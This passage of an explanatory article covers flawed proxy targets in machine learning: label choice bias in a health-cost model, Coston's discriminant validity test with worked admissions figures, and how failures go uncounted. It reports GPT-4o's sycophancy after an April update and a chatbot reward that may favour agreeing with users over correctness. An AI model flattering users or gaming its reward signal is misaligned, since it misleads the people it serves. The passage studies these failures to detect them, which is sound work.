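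Suppose two groups of patients are equally ill, but the health system spends 20% less on one of them. A model that predicts every patient's cost perfectly will rank patients in that group below equally ill patients in the other. The model would get a perfect score on held-out cost data, so finding the error requires a measure of health.

This is a clear case of a wrong measure, because the model can fail even on patients like those it was trained on. Guerdan and colleagues call the problem "label choice bias" because the harm came from the choice of what to predict. The remedy is to choose a label closer to medical need.

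### Does the model predict something it shouldn't?

Coston proposes a statistical test that could catch some of these mistakes before deployment. It tests for *discriminant validity*, a term from psychology for the requirement that a measure should not capture something else. A questionnaire for depression, for example, should not be equally good at detecting anxiety. The test applies to models that predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

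1. Choose one or more *permissible* outcomes, which are reasonable proxies for the real goal, and an *impermissible* one, which the model should not be predicting.
2. Recalibrate the model's scores separately for each outcome, so that differences in how common the outcomes are don't distort the comparison.
3. Measure the average prediction error, or loss, for each outcome.
4. Declare the model valid in this respect only if the data show, with high confidence, that the loss is greater for the impermissible outcome than for every permissible one.

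Suppose a university wants to predict which applicants will thrive. It chooses good grades as the permissible outcome and being male as the impermissible one, and each is true of half the applicants. The model gives half of the applicants a high score. Of these, 70% get good grades and 60% are men, compared with 30% and 40% of low scorers. After recalibration, the average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for grades and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for gender, so the model would pass with a large enough sample.

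The result may change if the university adds employment after graduation as a second permissible outcome. Suppose half of all applicants find a job, including 58% of those with high scores and 42% of the rest. The error for employment is then 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.244, slightly more than for gender, so the model should fail.

In Coston's admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. Passing requires evidence that the model predicts success better than it predicts the attribute, so a failure is inconclusive. The model may predict race as well as it predicts success, or there may be too little data to show the difference. In either case, she recommends that developers reconsider what they are predicting and whether the data are suitable.

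The test's result depends on which impermissible outcome the designer names. For the health-care algorithm, a designer could compare how well the model predicts serious illness with how well it predicts high cost. A model trained on cost would probably fail. But if the designer chose race as the impermissible outcome, the model might pass because it could predict illness much better than race, even while underestimating the needs of Black patients. Coston says explicitly that this is not a fairness test.

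Designers could adapt the idea to a chatbot by comparing how well its reward predicts agreement with the user and how well it predicts correctness. They would need labels for both and would have to think of sycophancy as a possible problem before testing. The test doesn't address external validity, which is whether results in one setting hold in another. A reward could pass the test on ordinary answers and still favour agreement among the highest-scoring ones.

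### Failures without a denominator

Case reports can't show how often deployed proxies fail. People investigated these three systems because the failures were visible or because outsiders had reason to check. Published investigations rarely cover proxies that work as intended or that fail in ways nobody measures. The March version of GPT-4o could easily have gone uninvestigated, since its sycophancy drew much less attention before the April update made the problem obvious.

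OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the previous year. It withdrew one, but the failure rate may be higher than one in five because the other updates may have had faults that drew fewer complaints. Meta's experience with proxymate doesn't establish the rate, because it mainly concerns proxies the company examined before relying on them.

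The causes are also uncertain, because the April update combined several changes and OpenAI's published explanation doesn't separate their effects. OpenAI could measure the effect of the thumbs-up signal by training the same update without it and comparing the two models' sycophancy.

To estimate a failure rate, a company would have to record every launch that relied on a proxy and later measure the real outcome for a random sample of them, including those that seemed to go well.
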